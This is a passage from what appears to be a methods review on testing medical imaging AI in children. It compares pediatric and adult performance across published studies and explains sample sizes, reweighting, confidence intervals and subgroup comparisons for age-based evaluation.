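*Unlocking Robust Segmentation Across All Age Groups via Continual Learning* (Liu, Gatidis and colleagues, 2024) tested the same tool on the same public collection of child scans, using a different list of 19 structures, and reported the results by age. The mean Dice score was 0.53 at ages 0 to 3, 0.63 at 4 to 6, 0.61 at 7 to 9, 0.75 at 10 to 12 and 0.71 at 13 to 16, compared with 0.84 in adults. The adult scans came from the tool's developers and may include some it was trained on, so the gap between children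 and adults is probably exaggerated, but the trend among children doesn't depend on the adult scans.

The team also measured how much of the tool's outline ran close to the expert's, a score that doesn't penalize small organs the way Dice does. It fell from 91% in adults to 52% at ages 0 to 3, so the tool was drawing worse outlines for the youngest children. When the team enlarged the children's scans by half before running the tool, Dice rose from 0.53 to 0.67 in the youngest and hardly changed in teenagers. Body size accounts for some of the loss, but well over half of the gap with adults remained.

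Retraining helped more. Liu and colleagues trained one network on adults only and an identical one on adults and children together. At ages 0 to 3, the adult-only network scored 0.57 and the other scored 0.82. Both scored about 0.91 on adults. The young children's images evidently contained enough information for a network to learn the outlines.

*Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets* (2024) made a similar comparison for seven organs. Laborie and colleagues report that the adult-trained version scored between 0.07 and 0.65 at ages 0 to 2, depending on the organ, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 in adults. According to the study's abstract, only the bladder and spleen scored below 0.5 in this age group, and the liver and kidneys were steady at all ages. A best score of 0.65 seems inconsistent with that, so the range may leave out the organs whose scores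 stayed steady. The test also had only 50 children in five age bands, or about ten per band if they were evenly spread. The direction of the result is believable because other studies agree with it, but the 0.07 figure is too uncertain to use for planning.

Children can also have diseases that are missing from adult data, such as hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer of early childhood. *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma* used scans from a clinical trial whose CT patients had a mean age of 28 months. On 48 test scans, a model trained on adult data scored 0.55 against the experts' agreed outline, while a model trained on children's data scored 0.86.

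### The tools that transferred

However, a few tools seem to work about as well in children as in adults. AI-Thyroid is a commercial product that uses ultrasound images to judge whether a lump in the thyroid gland is malignant. A 2025 study in the review tested it on 128 children from hospitals in South Korea and the United States. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in earlier adult studies. The tool performed well in both countries even though 41% of the lumps were malignant in one group of patients and 18% in the other. The reference diagnoses came from surgery or biopsy, which is stronger evidence than a radiologist's opinion. But the researchers excluded 18 of the original 150 children because they had no definite diagnosis, and those may have been the difficult cases.

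An earlier thyroid model, from Duke University, caught 87.5% of the malignant lumps in 139 patients up to age 21, but its specificity was 36.1%, so it flagged nearly two out of three benign ones. Its specificity in adults was already only 52%, with a sensitivity of 87%. Chance could account for a good part of the 16-point drop, because the 36.1% comes from 83 benign lumps (95% confidence interval about 27 to 47%) and the adult figure comes from a test on just 99 lumps. The contrast with AI-Thyroid also can't show that one model transferred to children and the other didn't, because specificity at one threshold and AUROC measure different things.

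The other exception is a commercial program that outlines organs in the head and neck for radiotherapy. Its testers found no significant difference between adults and children for any organ. When patients lay on their backs as usual, the testers judged the outlines of 13 of 16 organs good enough for clinical use. When patients were rotated or face down, some Dice scores fell to 0.1 or less at all ages, so position mattered far more than age. But only 26 of the 98 patients were children, the youngest aged 1, and the results combine all ages. A test that small could easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy, particularly in infants, so it doesn't show that the program works equally well in children and adults.

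The following table sets the exceptions beside some of the losses. All rows come from Laborie and colleagues.

| Task | Children tested | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid lumps, AI-Thyroid | 128, mean age 15.5 | AUROC 0.92 to 0.94 | AUROC 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Thyroid lumps, Duke model | 139, median age 17.5 | Specificity 52% | Specificity 36% |
| Head and neck outlines | 26, ages 1 to 17 | Not given separately | No significant difference |
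| Brain outlines | About 6, ages 2 to 4 | Dice 0.72 to 0.76 | Dice 0.82 |
| Lung outlines | 42 radiographs, ages 11 to 17 | Dice 0.95 | Dice 0.94 |
| Lung outlines | 52 radiographs, under 2 | Dice 0.95 | Dice 0.37 |

Age explains much of the pattern. The thyroid patients were mostly teenagers, whose bodies are close to adult size, and nobody has shown that AI-Thyroid works in a five-year-old. The part of the body probably matters too. A toddler's head is much closer to adult size than a toddler's chest or abdomen, which would fit the results for the brain and the head and neck.

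The third difference is in what the tool has to recognize. Many of the malignant thyroid lumps in the teenagers were papillary carcinomas, which adults get too. But a model trained on adults has had no examples of a hepatoblastoma or a large healthy thymus, and its limit for normal heart size is wrong for infants. None of these explanations fits every result. A commercial lung nodule tool found only 26 to 39% of nodules in patients aged 12 to 18, even though that age group should have been easy. Models for outlining stroke damage also lost accuracy on brain scans of children aged 1 to 4, and the best model's score fell from 0.79 to 0.57. Because there were so few successes, these explanations are reasonable guesses about where to expect trouble, but they can't replace a test.

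### Newer and more general models

Most of the tools above learned one task from one collection of images. Developers now often start from a foundation model, which has already learned from a very large set of images, and adapt it to the task. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) tested whether this broader experience makes models less dependent on adult anatomy. The study adapted six foundation models and two conventional networks using adult chest radiographs from Vietnam, then tested them on other adults from the same collection and on PediCXR, a Vietnamese collection of children's radiographs.

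The main measure was macro-AUROC, the plain average of the AUROCs for five labels: pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumor, other diseases and no finding. The best models scored about 92% in adults and 78 to 80% in children. The average over all eight models after full retraining on the adult images was lower, at 86% in adults and 69% in children. When the researchers retrained only the final layer of BioViL-T, a medical foundation model, it scored 81% in adults and 39% in children, which is worse than chance.

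Adult scores were a poor guide to which models would work best in children, so a hospital relying on them could easily have chosen a worse one. With full retraining, BioViL-T and DenseNet-121, a conventional network, both scored about 88% in adults but only 68% and 66% in children. BiomedCLIP, another medical foundation model, scored 85% in adults and 75% in children with its final layer retrained. RAD-DINO, which was trained only on chest radiographs, was the steadiest, scoring near 79% in children however much of it the researchers retrained.

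It is unclear how much of the drop is due to age, as Inácio and colleagues acknowledge, because the two collections differ in several other ways. Three radiologists labeled each adult training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it, whereas only one reader labeled each child's image. The label "other diseases" also has a different meaning in each collection, because the children's collection has separate labels for several conditions that the adult one would group together. A model could therefore be right about an image and still be scored as wrong. Some diseases were also rare in the children's collection, which makes their AUROCs unreliable, yet each of the five labels counts equally in the average.

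The heart-size experiment by Erdman and colleagues also used PediCXR, under its earlier name VinDr-PCXR. AuntMinnie describes it as the only large public set of children's chest radiographs. The two studies measured different things, but a quirk of the collection could affect both.

There is much less evidence in children for general multimodal models, which take an image and answer questions in words. MedGemma, a small medical model that accepts images and text, had answered 84% of questions correctly on a 200-case chest X-ray benchmark, compared with 77% for the best radiology resident. When Muringathuparambil and colleagues tried it on children's chest radiographs at an African health-AI event, it reported a normal heart and clear lungs in an infant with a large build-up of fluid around the heart. It found a swallowed object on an upright radiograph of a child, but missed the same object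 when the child lay rotated on their back, and added diagnoses that the image did not support.

These few illustrative cases show that such errors happen, but there is no accuracy rate to show how often. The errors can't all be attributed to age, because the model also failed to name tuberculosis in an adult with classic signs. Larger general models may well do better, but a high score on an adult benchmark is not evidence that they would do better on infants.

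### A comparison with dark skin

Dermatology has a similar shortage, since collections of skin photographs have long included few patients with dark skin. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested three algorithms on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, including roughly 200 of light skin and 200 of dark skin. All three did worse on dark skin, and retraining on varied images closed the gap for the algorithms the team could retrain. Those algorithms are now several years old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The design is still better than most of the tests in children, because the team matched patients with light and dark skin on age, sex and type of diagnosis. Researchers can't match children to adults on age, but they could match them on hospital, machine and disease, which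 few of the studies in children have done.

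## How many children a test needs and how to recruit them

The hypothetical test set of 1,000 chest radiographs includes ten children with the finding. The testers would need about 200 to estimate sensitivity in children to within five percentage points. How they recruit those children matters as much as the number, because it determines which other figures they can trust.

### Estimating sensitivity in children

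Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give the standard formula, first published by N. M. Buderer in 1996. Applied to children, it has two steps:

$$n_{\text{with finding}} = \frac{z^2 \, S(1-S)}{L^2}, \qquad n_{\text{children}} = \frac{n_{\text{with finding}}}{\text{prevalence}}$$

Here $S$ is the sensitivity the testers expect, $L$ is the margin they will accept on either side of it, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity near 85% and a margin of 5 points, the first step gives 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196 children with the finding. If a quarter of children have the finding, the test needs 784 children. If children make up 4% of examinations, the testers must collect about 19,600 consecutive patients to get them.

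The same formula gives the number of healthy children needed to estimate specificity. The 784 children include 588 healthy ones, more than enough for the same margin of error. Finding enough sick children is usually the limiting factor.

Halving the margin quadruples the number. A margin of 2.5 points takes 784 sick children, while a margin of 10 points takes only 49.

The number of sick children needed also depends on the expected sensitivity, and the adult figure is a risky guess. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 139 sick children. If sensitivity in children is really 60%, the margin with 139 is about 8 points, and keeping it to 5 would require 369. Testers who don't know what sensitivity to expect can assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, 385 sick children.

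The figure of 19,600 is also an average, so a hospital that stops there has roughly an even chance of ending up with fewer than 196 sick children. About 21,500 patients would give a 90% chance of reaching 196. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea more generally. Its method replaces the single guess about performance with a range of plausible values, then finds the sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance of a narrow enough interval.

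Researchers often skip sample size calculations or use them carelessly. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of 40 diagnostic accuracy articles in leading eye journals, only one of which reported calculating its sample size in advance. *Neonatal sepsis*, a study of a blood marker for infection in newborns, calculated that it needed 38 confirmed cases for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, then recruited 75 babies, which would be enough only if at least half of them were infected.

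### Detecting a gap between children and adults

Showing that a model does worse in children is a different task from estimating its sensitivity. The number of positive cases needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the sensitivities in adults and children. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gap is real. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the test needs about 197 adults and 197 children with the finding. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 683 in each group.

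Testing more adults slightly reduces the number of sick children needed. The 240 adults with the finding in the invented test set would reduce it from 197 to 178, but even an unlimited supply of adults could not reduce it below 126. With only ten sick children, the test would detect a true fall from 90% to 80% about one time in eight, so a result of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the AI performs as well in children as in adults.

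### When each age band must stand alone

If a claim covers infants, the test set needs enough infants to support it. Three age bands with 196 sick children each require 588 sick children, which means recruiting 2,352 children if a quarter of each band has the finding. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that testers can set a precision target within each minority subgroup, which is the right approach here.

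If testers collect images from consecutive patients, the rarest age band determines how long collection takes. The invented test set has two sick children under 2 per thousand images, so finding 196 of them would take about 98,000 images. By then the testers would also have around 490 sick children aged 2 to 11 and nearly 24,000 sick adults, far more than they need. No one would pay experts to label all those images, so testers who must report results for children under 2 need another way to choose cases.

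### AUROC and calibration

AUROC takes fewer children for what looks like the same margin, because every sick child is compared with every healthy one. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend a formula that their software solves by trying one sample size after another. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, rearranged it so that it gives the number directly:

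$$N = \frac{A\delta + \sqrt{A^2\delta^2 + 16A(1-\delta)}}{4}, \quad A = \frac{C(1-C)}{SE^2\,\phi(1-\phi)}, \quad \delta = \frac{1-C}{2-C} + \frac{C}{1+C}$$

$C$ is the expected AUROC, $\phi$ is the prevalence, and $SE$ is the standard error, which is the margin divided by 1.96. For an AUROC of 0.85, a prevalence of 25% and a margin of 0.05, the test needs about 310 children, 78 of them with the finding. Those 78 are too few to check whether the decision threshold suits children, because a sensitivity of 85% would have a margin of about 8 percentage points.

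Measuring calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, takes more children. Calibration matters for tools that report a risk. If a model gives a group of children a 20% chance of pneumonia, about 20% of them should have it. A small sample can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model for hospital patients with covid-19, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the measured risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests.

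Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, suggested at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. For the covid-19 model, they calculate that a test needs 347 patients to estimate AUROC, but 949 to estimate the calibration slope, including 408 whose condition worsened. The slope measures whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, and its ideal value is 1.

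The same formulas can be applied to children, again with an AUROC of 0.85 and a prevalence of 25%. With 784 children, the ratio of observed to predicted cases would have a confidence interval of about 0.89 to 1.13 if the true ratio were 1, which is narrow enough to detect a model that badly overestimates risk on average. Estimating the slope to within 0.15 would take about 870 children. This figure assumes that scores (as log-odds) follow bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy children. Riley and colleagues would use that assumption only as a last resort, so a small pilot study would be a better basis for the estimate.

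| Aim, at 25% prevalence | Children with the finding | All children |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity near 85%, within 10 points | 49 | 196 |
| Sensitivity near 85%, within 5 points | 196 | 784 |
| Detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% (plus 197 adults with the finding) | 197 | 788 |
| AUROC near 0.85, within 0.05 | 78 | 310 |
| Calibration slope near 1, within 0.15 | about 220 | about 870 |

These are numbers of children with usable results, not numbers of images. If a tenth of the children recruited are likely to have no reference diagnosis, a test that needs 784 children has to recruit 872.

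The calculations also treat the model as finished. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, note that the usual interval reflects only the size of the test sample, although training on different patients would have produced a somewhat different model. In their case study, this variation in training accounted for 78% of the uncertainty in the calibration slope. A hospital judging a product on sale can ignore it, but it matters to a developer who plans to retrain the model, and the new version will need its own test.

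### Choosing which cases to include

Suppose a general hospital sees 19,600 patients over some period, 784 of them children. Labeling all the images gives the right patient mix and enough children, but most of the effort goes into the 18,816 adults. If testers instead keep every child and a random one in 24 adults, they have 784 of each. The estimate for children is exactly as good, and the experts label images from 1,568 patients instead of 19,600.

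| Design | What it estimates well | What it distorts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive patients | Overall performance at that hospital | Nothing in the mix, but there may be few children | Collect for longer |
| A fixed quota for each age band | Performance in each band | The overall figure, and sometimes the season | Weight each band to its real share |
| All children and a fraction of adults | Performance in children and the gap with adults | The overall figure | Weight adults back up |
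| A separate test set of children only | Performance in children | Any comparison with adults from elsewhere | Add adults from the same hospital |
| Extra positive cases | Sensitivity, even for rare findings | Prevalence, predictive values and often severity | Weight to the real prevalence; add the missing mild cases |

Quotas can skew the test set if testers fill them in the order patients arrive. The quota for older children might be full by February while the one for infants stays open until August, so the infants' images would include fewer winter infections. Drawing cases at random from a full year's archive avoids this.

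Adding positive cases, usually called enrichment, saves the most work when the finding is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, a hospital would need 3,920 consecutive children to find 196 with the disease. With enrichment, it could recruit 196 children with the disease and 196 without it, 392 in all, and get the same margin for sensitivity and specificity.

Trials of laboratory tests already add extra samples when cases are rare. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a trial of a test for many respiratory infections at once. The planners based the sample size on an average prevalence of 10% across the infections, which did not guarantee enough cases of the rarer ones, so the protocol allowed stored and artificially prepared samples. Basing the sample size of a medical imaging test on an average across patient groups likewise does not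 guarantee enough children.

Enrichment makes sensitivity look better than it is if the extra cases are unusually easy to detect. Staff who search old reports for "definite pneumonia", for example, will find the children whose pneumonia was easy to see. The extra cases should be a random draw from all the children who had the disease, however faint it was on the image. Enrichment also inflates the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged child is really sick. With a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the positive predictive value is 85% if half the children in the test are sick, 65% if a quarter are and 39% if a tenth are. Testers therefore have to recalculate it for the prevalence in the target population.

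### What reweighting repairs and what it costs

Reweighting counts some cases more than others so that the mix matches the target population. Each case in group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the target population}}{\text{group's share of the test set}}$$

In the design with 784 children and 784 adults, children are half the test set but 4% of the hospital's patients, so each child gets a weight of 0.08 and each adult 1.92. If a quarter of each group is sick, and sensitivity is 90% in adults and 60% in children, overall sensitivity is 75% without the weights and 88.8% with them. The weighted figure is the same as in a consecutive sample.

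Unequal weights cost precision, because the result leans on fewer cases. A standard approximation in survey statistics gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

For the 1,568 patients above, this is about 850. The overall figure is less precise than one from 1,568 consecutive patients, but a consecutive sample of that size would have included only about 63 children.

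Weighting a small group up loses much more information. Suppose a developer takes the original 1,000 radiographs, 40 of them from children, and wants an overall figure for a hospital where 25% of patients are children. Each child gets a weight of 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 and each adult 0.75/0.96 = 0.78. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,148, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,148, or about 465, less than half the actual number of radiographs.

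Overall sensitivity would fall from 88.8% to 82.5%, and its margin of error would roughly double from 4 points to 8, because ten sick children would determine a quarter of the result. Weighting doesn't improve the estimate for children, which is still based on six detected cases out of ten. It also can't represent patients missing from the test set, such as infants in a set that starts at age 2, or mild cases in a set of severe ones.

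It is better to recruit too many children and weight them down than to recruit too few and weight them up.

### Should a sample mirror the population?

Deliberately recruiting a higher proportion of children than the population has goes against a common belief that a good sample should match the population's makeup. Epidemiologists debated that belief in 2013. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accept that opinion polls and some public health work need representative samples, but argue that a scientific study should not aim for one. They point out that immunologists choose very unusual hamsters that suit the experiment, rather than a representative sample.

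Most of the replies agreed, except about descriptive studies, which measure how often something occurs, and that exception matters here. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, separates these from studies of cause and effect and calls representativeness critical for them. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, make the same exception, but add that any representative sample soon represents a past population, because populations change.

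Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013) disagreed more strongly. They describe a large American study of volunteers in which heavy drinkers had fewer strokes than expected, although alcohol raises blood pressure. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study may be unusually fit in other ways, so an unrepresentative sample can give the wrong answer about causes too. They would decide case by case whether a study needs a representative sample.

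Rothman and colleagues replied in *When it comes to scientific inference* (2013) that a representative sample is not the most effective way to study how an effect varies with age. They repeated in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (2014) that researchers who want to know about subgroups must design the study around those subgroups. In *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (2025), Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani think the original argument conflated estimating an effect in a particular population with understanding how it varies with other factors. A sample that mirrors the population suits the first purpose, and a sample with many unusual people suits the second.

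A test of a medical imaging model has both purposes. Sensitivity measures how often the model flags a sick patient, so Elwood's exception for measurements of how often something happens applies to it. The sick infants in the test need to resemble the sick infants the tool will be used on, including the mild and awkward cases. But Rothman and colleagues are right that infants don't need to make up the same share of the test set as of the hospital's patients.

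A sensible test set mirrors the target population within each age band and includes enough patients in each band to estimate performance precisely. Weighting each band's results by its share of the target population can then give an overall figure, if needed.

Ebrahim's warning about volunteers applies within each band. A thousand children from a specialist clinic may be less useful than two hundred from the emergency department where the tool will run. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) gives an extreme case from survey research. In early 2021, a survey of American Facebook users received about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated covid-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A panel survey that followed good practice came close to the official figure with about 1,000 people.

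### Where to find the children

Children's hospitals have the most pediatric cases, and their specialist radiologists give better reference diagnoses. But their patients are sicker than children at general hospitals, and these hospitals treat so few adults that it is hard to tell whether a difference in the tool's accuracy between children and adults is due to age or to the hospital. If the tool is meant for general hospitals, it is better to recruit from several that treat both age groups, even if each contributes only a hundred or so children. Riley and colleagues also suggest combining records from several hospitals to reach the required sample size.

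Shared registries and the image archives of clinical trials are most useful for rare diseases, which no single hospital sees often. The hepatoblastoma scans mentioned earlier came from such an archive. These collections usually include only children with the disease, so they can be used to measure sensitivity but not specificity. Images of healthy children or children with other illnesses must come from elsewhere, preferably from the same hospitals and machines, or the comparison may partly measure differences between scanners. Owners often require an application, and approval can take time, so applying before the rest of the plan is fixed can help.

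Hospitals that won't release images can run the test themselves. The developer sends them the finished model, and each hospital returns the number of detected and missed cases in each age band. Adding these up gives the same sensitivity as pooling the images would. If three hospitals detect 60 of 70, 50 of 60 and 55 of 66 sick children, the total is 165 of 196, or 84%. To calculate a pooled AUROC, the hospitals have to share the model's score and the reference diagnosis for each patient. All the hospitals must agree beforehand on age bands, on what counts as a positive case and on who supplies the reference diagnosis, because nobody can relabel the images centrally afterwards.

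This is simpler than federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together by exchanging model updates instead of images. In *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning*, Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on four collections of adult images and one of children's images. Federated learning doesn't reduce the number of children needed for the test.

Anyone can start testing a chest X-ray tool on PediCXR, a collection of 9,125 children's radiographs from Vietnam, of which 1,397 form a test set. About 12% of the collection shows pneumonia, so the test set should include around 170 cases. That is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% with a margin of error of about 5.4 percentage points if each case is a different child, but Lotfinia and colleagues warn that some patients may have several radiographs. For a model trained only on PediCXR's training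 images, they measured an AUROC of 0.80 for pneumonia (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.83).

PediCXR is a reasonable source of images of infants and toddlers but not of teenagers, because its median age is 2 and the heart-size experiment by Erdman and colleagues used it for ages 0 to 10. The Guangzhou pneumonia radiographs cover ages 1 to 5, which leaves out newborns and schoolchildren. For CT, the public collection of 359 child scans used to test TotalSegmentator extends to about age 16. But Liu and colleagues had to divide it into five bands to see the effect of age, which left an average of about 70 scans in each.

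Another drawback of public images is that the model may have been trained on them. A hospital buying a product should ask the vendor which public collections were used to train it or the foundation model it is built on. If the vendor doesn't know, the hospital's own recent images are safer. Even a few hundred of those, drawn at random from the children it treats, may be better evidence for that hospital than several thousand public ones.

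## Reporting and comparing results by age group

The hypothetical model detected 216 of 240 sick adults and 6 of 10 sick children. Printed as 90% and 60%, the two results look equally solid, so each needs a confidence interval beside it. For sensitivity and specificity, the Wilson interval is a good default:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

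Here $\hat p$ is the share of cases the model got right, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is again 1.96. The interval is 86% to 93% for adults and 31% to 83% for children, so the model might miss anywhere from about one in six sick children to about two in three.

### Which intervals hold up in small groups

Many people learn a simpler formula, the Wald interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If the model had detected all ten sick children, this interval would run from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty despite the small sample. The Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%.

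André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how reliable such formulas are. They took the outputs of 19 models on 12 image classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs and treated that distribution as the true one. They drew thousands of samples of each size from it and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value, which should happen 95% of the time.

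With ten cases, the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The percentile bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random redraws of the same cases, did so 91% of the time, and a refined version called BCa did so 88% of the time. The Wald interval did poorly. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", was wider than it needed to be (for 6 correct out of 10, it gives 26% to 88%). Above about 25 cases, the choice between Wilson and the bootstrap hardly mattered. These results should also apply to sensitivity, which is also a share of cases the model got right. BCa is the default bootstrap method in SciPy, a popular Python library, so testers who don't choose a method may get one that works poorly for ten children.

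Ten cases give little information, even with a better formula for the confidence interval. With that many cases, André and colleagues found that the interval was typically about 50 percentage points wide for classification and 20 points wide for outlining organs or lesions. Narrowing it to 10 points took about 250 cases for classification and 50 for outlining. They suggest that outlining needs fewer cases because an outline is graded on every pixel, whereas a classification is only right or wrong. For an average Dice score in ten patients, the interval based on Student's *t* distribution was the most reliable, at 92.5%.

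### When the model misses nobody

A perfect score in a small group is easy to over-read. Suppose the model really misses 26% of sick children. It then detects each one with a probability of 74%, and the chance that it detects ten in a row is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Ten out of ten is therefore still just compatible with a miss rate of 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general formula for the upper limit when $n$ patients have no events:

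$$u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 10$, $u$ is 0.26. The limit is one-sided because the question is how high the miss rate could be.

When a model misses none of $n$ sick children, a popular shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate at $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves the rule for samples above 30. For ten children it gives 30%, which is somewhat too high. The model would have to detect 59 sick children without a miss to bring the exact limit below 5%.

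### Testing the difference itself

Now suppose the model detected 9 of the 10 sick children, the same 90% as in adults, and the hospital requires a sensitivity above 80%. The adult interval (86% to 93%) is entirely above 80%, but the children's interval (60% to 98%) extends below it. A summary saying that the model "meets the target in adults but not in children" would suggest a difference between the groups, even though their measured sensitivities are identical.

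The same mistake occurs in medical trials. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) describes an invented blood pressure drug that cuts the risk of death by 27% in patients aged 50 or over and by 29% in younger ones. The benefit is statistically significant only in the older group, because that group is larger. A direct test of the difference between the groups gives a p-value of 0.89, so there is no evidence that the drug's effect differs by age.

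One subgroup's result is often significant when another's isn't, even if the effect is the same in both. Horgan (2021), in *p value variability and subgroup testing*, considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the participants are split into two equal groups with the same effect, each group has about a 50% chance of detecting it. There is then a 50% chance that only one group's result will be significant.

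Testers should estimate the difference between age groups and report a confidence interval for it. In the original example (6 of 10 children), the gap in sensitivity is 30 percentage points. A standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives a range of 6 to 59 points, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.017. This is fairly good evidence that the model does worse on these children than on these adults, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap may not be due to age, because the children all came from another hospital. The gap in specificity is 10 points, with an interval from −1 to 27 and a p-value of 0.12.

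That second result doesn't show that specificity is equal, because the interval is consistent with both equal performance and a false alarm rate 27 percentage points higher in children. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, lists three possible explanations when an audit finds no gap: none exists, the audit looked at the wrong characteristics, or the group was too small to reveal one. Godolphin and colleagues note that because tests for differences have little power, researchers sometimes accept p-values up to 0.10 as evidence of a difference, but they should agree on this threshold beforehand.

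### The gap that chance creates

Fairness studies often summarize the results as one number, the best group's score minus the worst group's. This number is above zero even when the model works equally well in every group, because the groups' measured scores differ by chance.

If the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups of the invented test, the measured sensitivity for the 240 sick adults will be close to 90%. For the ten sick children, it can only be a multiple of 10%. The model will detect nine of the children 39% of the time. It will detect eight or all ten 54% of the time, and the measured sensitivities for children and adults will then differ by about 10 points. The average gap across all possible outcomes is 7.6 points.

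Comparing more groups widens the expected gap between the best and worst. Dividing the ten sick children into the three age bands used earlier, with two, five and three children, raises the expected gap among the four groups to about 28 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that most of the common summary measures of group differences have this flaw, and that it is largest when some groups are small. For the variance between $K$ groups, the excess has a simple form:

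$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the sampling variance of group $k$'s result. Testers can estimate the last term and subtract it. Bootstrap intervals need a second correction because redrawing the cases adds another layer of sampling noise. On a well-known dataset about income, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, and the corrected one did not. Lum and colleagues also object to the common habit of dropping small groups from the analysis, which avoids the noise by ignoring the patients.

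When there are only two groups, named in advance, the simplest remedy is to report the adults' score minus the children's score, keeping the minus sign if the result is negative. Chance raises this difference in some samples and lowers it in others, so it is correct on average.

For several groups, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, calculate the gap to expect from chance. They redraw the test patients at random 1,000 times. In each redraw $b$, they subtract every group's actual result $\hat m_j$ from its redrawn result $m^*_{jb}$, which removes any real difference, and then take the largest value minus the smallest:

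$$\Delta_b = \max_j\,(m^*_{jb} - \hat m_j) - \min_j\,(m^*_{jb} - \hat m_j)$$

The average gap across the redraws is the gap expected by chance. The p-value is essentially the share of redraws with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

A study of 117 chest radiograph models compared the gaps between patient groups with those expected by chance. At one American hospital, the median AUROC gap between racial groups was 0.060, compared with 0.046 expected by chance, and the gap was not significant in any model. The median gap in false alarm rates was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 expected by chance, and the gap was significant in 107 models. Gaps between age bands within hospitals were significant for false alarms in 116 models and for AUROC in 64. The youngest band included everyone under 40, so this is only indirect evidence about children, but it suggests that age affects how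 well models rank patients as well as where the threshold falls.

Lotfinia and colleagues also report the smallest gap that would have been significant, typically 0.082 for AUROC between racial groups at that hospital. Reporting this beside a non-significant result is good practice because it shows how large a gap the test could have missed.

### Several images of one patient

All of these calculations assume independent cases, which several radiographs of one child are not. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is

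$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the average number of images per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same patient. If the ten positive images came from four children and $\rho$ were 0.5, they would be worth about six independent cases.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured how treating images from the same patient as independent affects significance tests, using data with almost four images per patient. They shuffled the racial labels among patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A sound test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. Tests that treated every image as independent did so 13% of the time for AUROC, 21% for sensitivity and 52% for the false alarm rate. Tests that resampled whole patients, with all their images, did so 5% to 7% of the time.

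Testers can therefore either resample patients or keep one image per patient. If they keep one, choosing it at random is safest for measuring sensitivity, because the clearest image may show the disease at its most advanced. In the invented test, each child has one radiograph, but the 960 adult radiographs come from 870 patients, so the adult intervals above are slightly too narrow. Resampling patients is unreliable with only a handful, and four children would be too few.

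### Many comparisons, and groups chosen afterwards

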